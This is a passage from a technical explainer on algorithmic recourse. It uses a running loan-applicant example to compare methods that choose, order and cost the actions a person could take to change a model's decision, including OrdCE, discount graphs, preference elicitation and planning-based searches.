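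The program scores each action by the drop in the customer's predicted risk of leaving, minus 0.25 times the action's cost as a share of the highest cost. The 24-month contract has a cost of 3.5 and automatic payment has a cost of 1.0, so the contract has to reduce the predicted risk by about 0.18 more than automatic payment to score higher. That is a large difference, and it comes entirely from numbers that Kim and colleagues chose. The actions are also taken by the company rather than the customer. The company can offer a contract, but the record changes only if the customer signs it.

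An alternative is to learn from records of other people. *Follow the Herd* (2026) argues that it takes a lot of human effort to write common-sense knowledge about which changes are typical or expensive into a cost function. Its method trains a diffusion model, a kind of generative neural network, on historical data to produce low-cost recourse in one or more steps. This can replace hand-written costs, but hand-written actions are harder to replace because a lender's files usually contain people's features and not what they did to acquire them. If many applicants with certificates earn 54, the files don't show whether the certificate got them the job or the employer paid for the certificate.

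Naggita, Walter and Blum (2025), in *Learning Actionable Counterfactual Explanations in Large State Spaces*, start from named actions. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, a doctoral thesis, gives the details. One kind of high-level action changes several features by known amounts. Another brings certain features up to a required threshold, and a third is a single label for a whole bundle of actions, such as completing a particular training programme. For the first kind, the generator solves

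$$\min \sum_j \text{cost}_j\, a_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\top\Big(x + \sum_j a_j s_j v_j\Big) + b \ge \delta$$

where $a_j$ is 1 if the person takes action $j$ and 0 otherwise, $v_j$ lists the action's effects on the features, and $s_j$ is +1 or −1 depending on whether the person adds the item or removes it. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ belong to a linear decision model, and $\delta$ is a small margin.

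In the main experiments, the actions were 3,901 foods. Each food's effect was its nutrients, and its cost was its price or its calories. The decision models used people's nutrient intake and a few demographic features to classify them as healthy or unhealthy by body mass index or waist-to-hip ratio. On the waist-to-hip data, the average recommendation was two foods, which together changed 16 features. Feature-by-feature recommendations consisted of nine edits, one per feature. Each set of foods was the best answer for 27.5 people on average, while almost every list of feature edits was unique.

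Two foods are easier to remember than nine nutrient targets. Naggita also reports that people "improve" more with the foods, 12,765 against 4,484.5, but this number measures how far the new record is from the old one, and a larger change doesn't prove better health. One action in the thesis is to take cream of tartar, a baking ingredient, and Naggita warns readers not to use the recommendations for self-treatment. The program also has no preconditions, so it could recommend giving up a food that a person never eats. Because $v_j$ is fixed, the program could not represent Dana's Change job action, whose effect on her months in the job depends on when she takes it.

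Naggita and her co-authors first solved the problem for many people, then trained neural networks to predict the best set of actions from a person's record alone. The networks predicted exactly the right set of foods 92 per cent of the time for recommendations that suited more than 40 people. On a health survey with 100 artificial actions, they were 98 per cent accurate for these common recommendations, but 70 per cent accurate when the data included the rare ones.

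A trained network of this kind needs no access to the decision model and no list of what each action does, so it would be useful wherever good records exist. Naggita suggests using records of medical treatments, or of the colleges that school counsellors recommended to past students. In the experiments, though, the networks learned to choose actions from examples produced by the optimiser, which had a full list of actions and their effects that people had already written. Nobody has yet used this method to show that such a list can be recovered from what real applicants did.

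Language models are an obvious candidate for writing one, since they have read a great deal about courses, jobs and loans. Automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, already has a standard format for the result, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Dana's Study would look roughly like this:

```
(:action study
  :precondition (>= (savings) 3)
  :effect (and (certificate)
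               (decrease (savings) 3)
               (increase (months-in-job) 6)))
```

*LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey, describes systems in which a language model writes such entries from plain descriptions, or adds missing preconditions after a plan fails. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty models and found that some could write actions to complete a partly finished catalogue, and models have improved much since then. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes a method in which a language model drafts a catalogue from a description of each action. The method then revises the draft using feedback from sample problems, known plans for them, and landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every successful plan.

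Recourse researchers have also used language models in other ways. In Tabei's tree search, the model proposes feature edits. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) describes a chatbot, built on GPT-4 Turbo, that turns counterfactuals about heart disease into advice. Its guidelines recommend a second check by a language model on whether the advice is practical, and fixed rules to catch absurd advice, such as telling an overweight young patient to exercise less. The chatbot gives its advice in ordinary language, which a patient can follow but a planner cannot check for preconditions.

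Kim and colleagues went further and barred their language model from inventing actions. It classifies the reason a customer might leave and explains the action that the scoring formula has selected. In a side test, they had it pick an action from the catalogue, and its choice matched the formula's in only 3 of 135 cases. This shows that a sound catalogue leaves plenty of room for disagreement about what to recommend. It doesn't measure error, because the language model followed rules about the customer's likely reason for leaving, while the formula balanced risk against cost.

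Filling in a catalogue of recourse actions accurately is harder than choosing its format. Planning researchers can test a generated catalogue against known plans, but Dana has no known plan, so someone has to find out what the course costs, how long it takes and what employers near her pay people who have finished it. If the catalogue lists 54 for "Change job" and the true figure is 49, Dana will have spent 3,000 on a certificate and will still be saving at the lower rate.

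## When the order of actions matters

A catalogue lists the actions Dana can take. The order in which she takes them matters only if one action changes what another requires, does or costs.

Order is irrelevant if the actions have no preconditions, their effects commute, and their costs do not depend on the current state. Two actions $a$ and $b$ commute if taking them in either order leads to the same state:

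$$b(a(x)) = a(b(x)) \quad \text{for every state } x$$

Repeatedly swapping neighbouring actions can turn any order into any other. If no swap changes the final state or the total cost, all orders are equally good and an unordered list is enough.

A precondition can force an order only if another action affects it, so ruling out all preconditions is stricter than necessary. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Theory and Algorithms for Partial Order Based Reduction in Planning*, prove an exact test for when two actions can be swapped, provided that actions set features to fixed values. Suppose someone can take $a$ and then $b$. They can swap the two and reach the same state exactly when $b$ is already available at the start, neither action's effects contradict the other's preconditions, and the two actions don't set the same feature to different values. A planning program can use the test to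 skip orders that make no difference.

The order of actions can matter for three reasons, each of which can apply without the others. One action may satisfy another's precondition, which makes some orders impossible. The actions' effects may not commute, so the same actions can lead to different states in different orders. The effort an action takes may depend on the current state, so one order can take more effort than another even if both reach the same state.

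Automated planning mostly deals with when an action is allowed and what it changes. *Planning with Dynamically Estimated Action Costs* (2022) notes that cost is formally a function of the state and the action, but that in practice researchers almost always let it depend on the action alone. When a cost does vary with the state, the usual workaround, according to *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022), is to define several copies of the action, each with its own cost. Changing jobs could become two actions, one with a higher cost for people without a degree and one with a lower cost for people with a degree.

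In a structural causal model, by contrast, cost may be the only reason to choose one order over another. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (Makhija, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that interventions fixing different features at given values produce the same model in any order. If two interventions fix the same feature, the later value replaces the earlier one. Dana's Save action adds an amount that depends on her income, so it is not an intervention of this kind.

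### Dana's six orders

Dana can take her three actions in six different orders if she takes each one once. She starts at (40, 5, no, 24), and the lender requires a score of 60 and six months in the job.

| Order | Final state | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study, Change job, Save | (54, 5, yes, 6) | 64 | approve |
| Study, Save, Change job | (54, 3, yes, 0) | 60 | refuse |
| Save, Study, Change job | (54, 3, yes, 0) | 60 | refuse |
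| Save, Change job, Study | stops after Save | – | impossible |
| Change job, Study, Save | cannot start | – | impossible |
| Change job, Save, Study | cannot start | – | impossible |

The three impossible orders all put the new job before the certificate. Checking preconditions would exclude them, but two of the three remaining orders end in refusal.

In the successful order, Study takes Dana to (40, 2, yes, 30), Change job to (54, 2, yes, 0) and Save to (54, 5, yes, 6). If she saves before changing jobs, her savings grow by 1 instead of 3 because she is still on the lower income, and the six months she spends saving count towards a job she then leaves. Her score still reaches 60, so she fails only the test on months in the job. A second Save would fix that, taking her to (54, 6, yes, 6) with a score of 66, but the plan would then take 19 months instead of 13.

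Study and Save lead to the same state in either order, as long as Dana does both before changing jobs. Each changes her savings and her months in the job by amounts that are fixed while her income stays the same, so the order doesn't affect the totals. If she had started with savings of 2, however, she would have had to save before she could pay for the course.

Comparing Dana's records before and after the successful plan does not reveal that she has to save. Her savings fall from 5 to 2 and then return to 5, so the comparison shows only a higher income, a certificate and 18 fewer months in her job. Without Save, she would end with a score of 58.

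### Ordered Counterfactual Explanation

Dana's order comes from permission and effect. *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2021) deals with cost. Its method, OrdCE, returns a set of feature changes and an order for making them, using the fact that some changes follow from others at no added cost. As Beretta puts it, the cost of an action depends on changes to causes and not on changes to their effects, so when someone gets a new salary by changing jobs, the new salary adds no cost.

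OrdCE represents these side effects in an interaction matrix $M$. The entry $M_{i,j}$ is how much feature $j$ changes when feature $i$ rises by one unit, including effects that pass through other features. In an invented loan dataset, one more unit of education raises job skill by 1, and one more unit of job skill raises income by 6, so the entry from education to income is also 6. An extra hour of work per day raises income by 4 and lowers health by 0.5.

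Suppose the recommendation is to change each feature $j$ by $a_j$ in total, and $\sigma_k$ is the feature whose turn comes at step $k$. Earlier steps may already have produced part of the change. Kanamori and colleagues call the part that the person still has to make the "actual perturbation":

$$\Delta_k = a_{\sigma_k} - \sum_{l<k} M_{\sigma_l,\sigma_k}\,\Delta_l$$

The sum adds up the effects of the earlier steps on the current feature. OrdCE then chooses the changes and their order together, by minimising

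$$C_{\text{dist}}(a) + \gamma \sum_k s_{\sigma_k}\,|\Delta_k|$$

among the combinations that get the desired label. The first term is the usual distance between the old record and the new one. The second adds up the work left at each step, with scaling factors $s$ to make different features comparable. The number $\gamma$ sets how much this work counts against the distance.

In one example, the applicant has to work 1 more hour per day, raise their income by 4 and raise their health by 3. With all scaling factors set to 1, two of the possible orders compare as follows:

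- Work, income, health: the extra hour takes 1 unit of effort and raises income by the full 4, so nothing remains to be done about income. It also lowers health by 0.5, so the applicant has to raise health by 3.5. The total is 1 + 0 + 3.5 = 4.5.
- Health, work, income: the applicant raises health by 3 and then works the extra hour, which again takes care of income. The total is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4.

OrdCE therefore puts health first. Raising income first would be much worse, because the applicant would have to find all 4 units by other means. For example, the order income, work, health has a total cost of 4 + 1 + 3.5 = 8.5.

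But the half-unit advantage of starting with health depends on Kanamori and colleagues' assumption that later steps don't affect features the applicant has already changed. According to the matrix, working longer lowers health by 0.5, yet in the second order health doesn't fall. If it did, the applicant would end up only 2.5 above the starting point and would need another 0.5 units of effort to reach the target. Both orders would then take 4.5 units of effort.

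OrdCE finds differences between orders only because it treats a completed change as fixed. In a linear model where every side effect happens whenever its cause changes, the total change in each feature is a sum, so the order of the actions doesn't affect it. An applicant would then need 1 unit of effort on work, none on income and 3.5 on health in all six orders.

Kanamori and colleagues base this assumption on interventions in causal models, which hold a feature at its new value. The assumption is reasonable when something in the world also holds the value fixed. For example, a fixed salary would keep a person's income the same if they worked longer hours, but nothing comparable would keep their health the same.

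### Choosing the changes and the order together

The order can also affect which changes are worth recommending. For the same invented dataset, an ordinary method recommends raising income by 5. OrdCE, using the same distance measure, recommends raising job skill by 1 and then income by 6. This plan is further from the original record and changes more features, but the increase in job skill produces the whole increase in income, so the applicant only has to raise job skill.

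The alternative to these two steps is to raise income by 6 directly. Let $c_2$ be the distance for the change in job skill and $c_3$ the distance for the change in income. With scaling factors of 1, the objective value that OrdCE minimizes is $c_3 + 6\gamma$ for the direct change and $c_2 + c_3 + \gamma$ for the two-step version. The two-step version is therefore better if $\gamma > c_2/5$. If $\gamma$ is smaller, staying close to the original record carries more weight, and OrdCE recommends the pay rise alone.

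To solve the problem, Kanamori and colleagues extend the integer program used by Ustun and colleagues. They give every switch a third index for the step, so $\pi_{d,i}^{(k)}$ is 1 if the applicant makes change $i$ to feature $d$ at step $k$. The program becomes

$$\min \sum_{d,i,k} c_{d,i}\,\pi_{d,i}^{(k)} + \gamma \sum_k \zeta_k$$

where $c_{d,i}$ is the distance for the change and $\zeta_k$ is the size of the actual perturbation at step $k$. The constraints allow one feature per step and at most one step per feature. Others make sure that the final record gets the desired label, and Kanamori and colleagues write these for linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks.

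The remaining work depends on which features came earlier, so expressing it would normally mean multiplying unknowns together. The program avoids this by giving every feature a variable for the work done on it at each step. One pair of inequalities makes the variable equal the remaining work if the feature has its turn at that step, and another pair makes it zero otherwise. The whole problem is then mixed-integer linear, meaning that it is linear with some whole-number unknowns and some continuous ones. A standard solver can handle it, and a designer can add preconditions as further constraints. With $K$ possible steps, the program has about $K$ times as many variables and constraints as the unordered version, so Kanamori and colleagues recommend keeping $K$ small.

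Once OrdCE has an order, it removes the parts of the order that don't matter. It draws an arrow from each step to every later one, deletes the arrows between features that have no effect on each other, and then deletes those that the remaining arrows already imply. For example, "education, work per day, job skill" becomes "education before job skill", and the applicant can change working hours at any time, including in parallel with the other steps.

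Deleting an arrow is safe only if the matrix is complete. In *Some Orders Are Important*, Katz, Lee and colleagues (2024) warn that a planning model may be missing a precondition or an effect, and so treat two orders as equivalent when they are not. Users may also have preferences about order that the model does not include. The paper's planner lets users list the actions whose relative order matters to them. It then counts two plans as the same if they contain the same actions and keep the listed ones in the same order. In one planning problem, this reduced about 4 million least-cost plans to 8.

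### How OrdCE performed

Kanamori and colleagues tested OrdCE on two credit datasets, one on wine quality and one on diabetes. They trained three kinds of decision model on each, estimated the interaction matrix from the data with an algorithm for linear causal models, and allowed up to four steps. No earlier method looked for the order that takes the least work, so they wrote a baseline that first chooses the changes without considering order, then repeatedly picks the remaining change that takes the least work.

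In the main results, which use two distances, OrdCE had a lower average cost than this greedy method in all 24 comparisons. The gap varied a lot. The average fell from 3.35 to 1.57 for a neural network trained on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, but only from 3.23 to 3.20 for a random forest trained on German credit data.

OrdCE minimises exactly the quantity that the test measures, so it could hardly do worse than the greedy method unless the solver ran out of time. The results show how much worse the greedy method does because it chooses the changes before their order, but not whether people would find the new orders easier. Kanamori and colleagues left user experiments for future work.

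In one diabetes example, both methods recommended the same four changes, in body mass index, skin thickness, glucose and insulin, so only the order differed. The greedy method put them in that order, and OrdCE put them in the reverse order, which reduced the ordering cost from 0.825 to 0.528. Kanamori and colleagues consider OrdCE's order reasonable because it follows the arrows in the estimated causal graph. That is weak evidence because OrdCE computed the order from the same graph. The plan also includes "skin thickness −2.5", which a patient cannot carry out as a step.

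OrdCE was also slower. Each run had a limit of 300 seconds. A longer version of the paper, *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization* (2020), reports an average of 287 seconds for random forests on the FICO data with one of the distances. Many of those runs probably reached the limit before the solver had proved its answer was the best.

The method assumes that effects are linear because causal relationships usually have to be estimated, and linear ones are easier to estimate well. Dana's savings, however, don't respond linearly to her income. Raising it from 40 to 49 would not help her save any faster, but raising it to 50 would triple the amount she saves, and no single entry in the matrix can represent both effects. OrdCE also changes each feature at most once and lists only features whose total change is not zero, so its plans cannot include spending 3 from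 her savings and replacing it later.

### Steps that make later steps cheaper

*Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation*, by Naumann and Ntoutsi, allows a feature to change and later change back. In its opening example, a person cuts their working hours to study for a degree, then increases them again for a new job. In OrdCE, an earlier step can reduce how much a later step has to change a feature, whereas in Naumann and Ntoutsi's model the later step has to make the same change, but an earlier step can make it easier.

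The cost of an action is its direct effort multiplied by a discount:

$$c_i = b_i \times g_i$$

The designer chooses the unit for the effort $b_i$, such as years or money. The discount $g_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the state just before the action. A value of 1 leaves the effort unchanged, and 0 cancels it. Naumann and Ntoutsi calculate the discount from a graph in which an arrow from one feature to another means that the first affects how hard it is to change the second. If several arrows lead to the same feature, the discount is the average over those arrows.

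Their example is a person outside the United States who wants to move there, get a bachelor's degree and become a developer. The direct efforts are 15 for the move, 5 for the degree and 10 for the job. The graph has three relationships:

- Getting a degree takes half the effort outside the United States, because tuition is cheaper.
- Being in the United States gives a factor of 0.5 for getting the job, instead of 1.
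- Having a degree also gives a factor of 0.5 for the job, instead of 1.

If the person moves, then changes jobs and then studies, the move costs 15. The job change has a factor of 0.5 for location and a factor of 1 for the missing degree. These average 0.75, so the job change costs 7.5. The degree costs the full 5 because the person is now in the United States. The total is 27.5.

If the person studies first, the degree costs 2.5. The move again costs 15, and the job costs only 5, since both of its factors are now 0.5. The total is 22.5, although the person ends up with the same job, degree and location as in the previous order. The worst order is to get the job, then move, then study. It has no discounts and costs the full 30, as every order would if the model had no discounts.

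An action that does nothing itself to change the decision can also be worth adding if it costs less than it saves on later actions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues allow costs to vary with the state, but according to Naumann and Ntoutsi they represent relationships between features only as yes-or-no conditions. Such conditions can express that a job requires a degree, but not that a degree makes the job easier to get.

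Naumann and Ntoutsi tested their model on 100 people from census data whom a neural network had classified as earning less than \$50,000 a year. They used a genetic algorithm to find the sequences of actions. In their graph, more education makes it easier to increase capital gains (profits from selling assets) and to change occupation. Shorter working hours make it easier to get more education, and longer hours make it easier to increase capital gains.

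With the discounts, education was the most common first step, and it never came after capital gains. Changes to working hours also came before capital gains more often than without discounts. Without discounts, the actions were spread more evenly over the positions. The discounts improved the order while leaving the direct effort of the lowest-effort sequences about the same. Naumann and Ntoutsi did not test the discounts on their other dataset, German credit, where they could not build a meaningful graph from the available actions.

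### Whether the order is only the designer's opinion

Naumann and Ntoutsi specified in their graph that education makes capital gains easier, and their program then put education first. This shows that the search uses the relationships in the graph, but it isn't evidence that people should study before investing. If Naumann and Ntoutsi had reversed the arrow, the program would presumably have put capital gains first. This objection applies less to OrdCE because it can estimate its matrix from data, though the estimate still depends on causal assumptions.

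The averaging rule makes the problem worse. Suppose the designer adds a third arrow to the job feature, from a driving licence the person doesn't have. Its factor is 1, so it should make no difference. But the average of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 is about 0.67, so the cost of getting the job rises from 5 to 6.7. A designer can therefore raise an action's cost by adding an arrow from an irrelevant feature.

A designer who omits the discounts is also making an assumption, that a degree never makes a job easier to get. Karimi and colleagues say that a cost function for a person's effort is generally difficult to define, and this difficulty applies to unordered methods too. Writing the discounts down at least lets other people dispute them.

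The designer also only has to get the directions of the arrows right, not the exact numbers. In the example about moving to the United States, the order of studying, moving and then changing jobs gets every available discount, so it would still take the least total effort if the individual efforts were different or the discounts were smaller.

This stops being true when each of two steps makes the other easier. Suppose getting a job takes 10 units of effort and getting a degree takes 5, and an employer would pay enough of the fees to halve the effort of the degree. If having the degree makes the job 20 per cent easier to get, studying first takes 5 + 8 = 13 units and starting with the job takes 10 + 2.5 = 12.5. If the figure is 30 per cent, studying first takes only 12. The best order then depends on how much the degree helps, which the designer has probably guessed.

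Orders that come from permission or effect are easier to defend. The table of Dana's six orders uses no cost figures, only assumptions about whether employers require the certificate, how much she can save on each income, and whether the lender counts months in the current job. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, but Dana or the lender can check them.

For costs, a better source than the designer is the applicant. De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, present a method called PEAR, which learns costs by asking people to choose between plans. In PEAR, the cost of changing feature $k$ from $s_k$ to $s'_k$ is

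$$w_k\,|s'_k - s_k| + \sum_{j} w_{jk}\,s_j$$

where the sum covers the features $j$ that affect how hard it is to change $k$. The weight $w_k$ is the person's own cost per unit of change, and $w_{jk}$ measures how much feature $j$ adds to the difficulty or takes away from it.

In an example with two features, both start at 1 and have to reach 2. The weights are $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0.5$ and $w_{12} = 1$, so a higher value of the first feature makes the second harder to change. Changing the first feature before the second has a total cost of 1 + (0.5 + 2) = 3.5, while the reverse order has a total cost of (0.5 + 1) + 1 = 2.5. Naumann and Ntoutsi's discounts never exceed 1, so they can remove an advantage but cannot raise a cost above the direct effort.

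PEAR starts with a rough estimate of the weights, based on the population. The person chooses the plan they prefer from a set of two to four, and PEAR adjusts the weights to fit that choice. It selects plans whose comparison should be especially informative, and it allows for some inconsistent answers. The person never has to say how many units of effort getting a degree takes.

De Toni and colleagues compared PEAR after ten questions with several methods that used average weights for everyone. On census data, PEAR found a successful plan for nearly all test users, at an average cost of 147, while Naumann and Ntoutsi's method succeeded for 78 per cent, at an average cost of 154. On a credit dataset, both had average costs of about 100, but PEAR succeeded for 89 per cent of users and the other method for 57 per cent.

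De Toni and colleagues simulated the users in this test with random weights and drew the arrows between costs by hand. PEAR therefore still relies on the designer's view of which features affect one another, although it replaces the designer's numbers. De Toni and colleagues also ran PEAR with some or all of the arrows removed. Without any arrows, the average cost rose from 147 to 173 on the census data and from 100 to 107 on the credit data, while the success rates hardly changed. Both increases are smaller than the standard deviations of the costs, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that knowing the arrows saves effort.

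*Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) continues this work with a method that asks people about their preferences and then considers the whole range of costs that fit their answers, rather than a single estimate. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) presents a graphical interface for asking about preferences.

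*Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) describes a method for cases where nobody knows a user's costs. Annotators received the records and preferences of 100 invented users and answered as if they were those users. They judged 60 per cent of the method's recommendations reasonable, against 33 per cent for the approach of Ustun and colleagues. However, the annotators were playing a part, and they were asked only which recommendation they would prefer and whether each was reasonable, not about the order of the steps.

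## Searching for a plan

Dana's three actions have only six orders, few enough to check by hand. With more actions, repeated actions or adjustable amounts, checking by hand soon becomes impossible, so a program has to search. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write the task as an optimisation problem. The applicant starts at the record $x_0$. At step $i$ they take action $a_{\sigma_i}$ with the amount $\rho_i$, which leads to the state $x_i = a_{\sigma_i}(x_{i-1}, \rho_i)$. The program looks for the actions, order and amounts that solve

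$$\min_{\sigma,\,\rho} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_{\sigma_i}(x_{i-1}, \rho_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_k) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; \text{pre}_{\sigma_i}(x_{i-1}, \rho_i) \text{ for every } i$$

where $c$ is the cost of an action, $\text{pre}$ is its precondition, and 1 is the label the applicant wants.

The decision model only has to accept the final state. Dana's score may fall along the way, and in her quickest plan it does.

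### Looking back at past actions

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, search over sequences of actions to review past decisions rather than plan future ones. They start from a record of what someone did, such as a course of therapy, and ask which steps should have been different, allowing changes to at most $k$ actions.

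Suppose Dana saved for four rounds, which left her with savings of 9 and a score of 58, and the lender refused her again. For $k = 1$ there is no better history, because replacing one round of saving with studying would have left her with a score of 50, and she could not have changed jobs without studying first. For $k = 2$ she could have studied, changed jobs and then saved twice, which gives a score of 70 and 12 months in the new job.

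Tsirtsis and colleagues solve the problem by working backwards from the last step. Let $h(s, r, c)$ be the best average result from state $s$ with $r$ steps to go and at most $c$ changes left. If the person really took action $a$ at that point, $h(s, r, c)$ is the larger of these two values:

- keeping $a$: $\; R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, h(s', r-1, c)$
- switching to the best other action $b$: $\; \max_{b \neq a} \big[ R(s,b) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, b)\, h(s', r-1, c-1) \big]$

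Here $R$ is the immediate reward and $P$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. Tsirtsis and colleagues calculate these probabilities from what actually happened, so that chance affects the alternative history in the same way as the real one wherever possible. An applicant planning ahead has no such record to use.

*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) also starts from an existing sequence, but defines a counterfactual explanation in formal logic. Suppose someone can carry out a sequence $\delta$ that leads to an outcome $\phi$. A counterfactual explanation is another sequence they can carry out, as close to $\delta$ as possible, that leads to the opposite of $\phi$. For a rejected job applicant, it would be a plan that gets them accepted.

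Which plan is closest depends on how distance is measured. One of Belle's measures is the difference in the number of actions. If Dana's original plan was four rounds of saving, then "Study, Change job, Save, Save" is at distance 0 because it also has four actions. The same plan without the last Save is at distance 1, although it is enough to get the loan and takes six months less. Belle also suggests using the cost of the actions. If the original plan is to do nothing, the closest successful plan by that measure is the lowest-cost one, which is the answer to the planning problem above.

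### Dana's greedy search

Suppose we compare Dana's plans by how many months they take. A greedy search looks one step ahead, picks the action that most improves her score, and never goes back. At the start she can study, which lowers her score from 50 to 44, or save, which raises it to 52. The search picks Save in every round. After five rounds, or 30 months, she has savings of 10 and the lender approves her. The search never reaches the better job, because she can't take it without the certificate.

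Looking two actions ahead would solve the problem in this case, because Study and Change job together bring her score to 58, while two rounds of Save bring it only to 54. But the catalogue should probably list enrolling on the course and passing it as separate actions. If it did, two actions would get her only as far as the certificate, with a score of 44, and the search would again select Save.

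A more reliable method, called uniform-cost search, is to keep every state found so far and always continue from the one that took the least time to reach. The table lists all the states Dana can reach within 12 months, followed by the first one the lender approves.

| Months | Actions | State | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | (40, 5, no, 24) | 50 | refuse |
| 6 | Study | (40, 2, yes, 30) | 44 | refuse |
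| 6 | Save | (40, 6, no, 30) | 52 | refuse |
| 7 | Study, Change job | (54, 2, yes, 0) | 58 | refuse |
| 12 | Study and Save, in either order | (40, 3, yes, 36) | 46 | refuse |
| 12 | Save, Save | (40, 7, no, 36) | 54 | refuse |
| 13 | Study, Change job, Save | (54, 5, yes, 6) | 64 | approve |

The lender refuses her in all six states she can reach within 12 months, and no action takes less than a month. The 13-month plan is therefore the quickest this catalogue allows.

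### A random forest as a map

Listing states works for Dana because her actions change the record by fixed amounts. If the amounts can vary, there are infinitely many possible records, and a search has to treat many of them as the same state. In *Extracting Actionability from Machine Learning Models by Sub-optimal Deterministic Planning*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2016) did this for random forests, which are sets of decision trees that vote on the label. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a number is below 1,000, so two records with the same results on every test always get the same label.

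Their example is a forest with two trees and three features. One feature is sex, which the method treats as fixed. The trees compare the second feature with 5 and the third with 1,000 and 1,500, which divides the possible records into 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cells. Each action moves a record from one cell to another at a given cost. The goals are the cells where the forest gives the desired label with at least the required probability, and the best plan is the sequence of actions that reaches a goal at the lowest total cost. For a man whose second and third features are 2 and 500, the best plan raises them to at least 5 and 1,500.

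An action can change several features at once. It can also list a feature whose value stays the same, which makes that value a precondition. In Dana's Change job action, the entry "certificate: yes to yes" would mean that she must already have the certificate and that she keeps it.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of features and questions. For a credit-card company's data with 14 features, there were 3.4 billion. Lyu and colleagues therefore do most of the searching in advance. From each starting cell, the program repeatedly explores the cell $s$ with the lowest value of

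$$g(s) + \alpha\,(z - p(s))$$

where $g(s)$ is the cost of reaching the cell, $p(s)$ is the probability the forest gives to the desired label there, $z$ is the required probability, and $\alpha$ is the average cost of an action. The second part is a rough guess at the remaining cost, and becomes zero at a goal. It would make Study look unpromising for Dana, but the program could still return to that state later, which a greedy search could not. The program stops when it has explored ten million more cells without finding a better goal, and stores the best one.

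For a new customer, the program finds the three most similar starting cells and looks up their stored goals. A planner then finds the lowest-cost way to reach one of those goals. It turns the task into a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables such as "take action $a$ at step $t$". Compulsory conditions require, for example, that each step begins where the previous one ended and that the last step ends at a goal. Each action also has an optional condition at each step, which is that the plan does not use the action there. Breaking this condition adds a penalty equal to the action's cost. A MaxSAT solver, a program for puzzles of this kind, meets all the compulsory conditions while keeping the total penalty as low as it can. The planner first looks for a one-step plan and allows more steps if there is none.

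On the credit-card data, the planner took 0.08 seconds per customer and an exact method took 6.59 seconds. Both found plans with an average cost of 33.20. The two methods' average costs were equal on eight of the ten datasets Lyu and colleagues tried and within 3 per cent on the other two. However, they estimate that preparing the stored goals for the credit-card data would take 48 days on 1,000 processor cores.

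They also tested a greedy method, whose plans for the credit-card data had an average cost of 525.61 and about 12 actions instead of three. Across all the datasets, its average costs were between 2 and 36 times the optimum. The costs came from a formula with random weights, so they can't be used to estimate how much effort people would waste by following greedy plans in real life, but the results show that greedy search can fail badly even on problems that weren't designed to make it fail.

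Choosing the goal before the plan also risks picking a goal that takes a long time to reach even with the best plan. *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP* (2025) describes a method that uses logical rules to find a counterfactual state, then plans a series of steps to reach it. If the chosen state for Dana were her current record with only her savings changed, to 10, even a perfect planner would have her save for 30 months. Lyu and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing goals that are easy to reach from similar starting points and giving the planner three of them.

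Their work came out four years before Verma and colleagues asked for sequences of actions, but it was about marketing. The data described customers, and the company took the actions, such as phoning them or sending one of seven kinds of promotion. The company wanted to turn customers with a predicted "negative profit" into profitable ones. A company knows what it can send and what that costs, so its catalogue of actions is easier to write than an applicant's. The company also pays for its own plan, whereas a lender that gives Dana a bad plan wastes her time and money.

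### Setting the amounts with gradients

A neural network doesn't divide records into convenient cells, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead use an outer search to choose the actions and their order, and an inner search to set the amounts. The outer search starts with the empty sequence. In each round it takes a sequence it has already tried, adds one action to the end, and passes the result to the inner search. When it reaches a limit, such as a maximum length, it returns the lowest-cost sequence it has found that satisfies every precondition and gets the desired label.

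The inner search borrows a technique for fooling neural networks with slightly altered images. For a fixed sequence of actions, it minimises

$$\lambda \max\big(0,\; g_0(x_k) - g_1(x_k)\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big[ c_{\sigma_i}(x_{i-1}, \rho_i) + \text{pre}'_{\sigma_i}(x_{i-1}, \rho_i) \big]$$

where $g_0$ and $g_1$ are the network's scores for refusal and approval. The first term disappears once the score for approval has caught up. The program increases the weight $\lambda$ while the network still refuses the final record, and reduces it after the record has crossed the decision boundary.

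The term $\text{pre}'$ is a penalty that replaces the precondition. Gradient methods measure how a small change in an amount affects the total, so they can't use a condition that is either true or false. For a condition such as savings > 3, the penalty is $\tau \exp(-\tau'(\text{savings} - 3))$, where $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are constants. It is negligible when savings are well above 3 and rises steeply as they fall below 3.

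Suppose Dana can save 0.5 a month in her new job, and the inner search has to find the number of months, $m$. Her score is 58 after Study and Change job, and each month of saving adds one point, so she needs 58 + $m$ ≥ 60, or two months of saving. She also needs six months in the job, so the search should find $m = 6$. This method would need a smooth approximation of her lender's rule, because approval switches on abruptly at six months.

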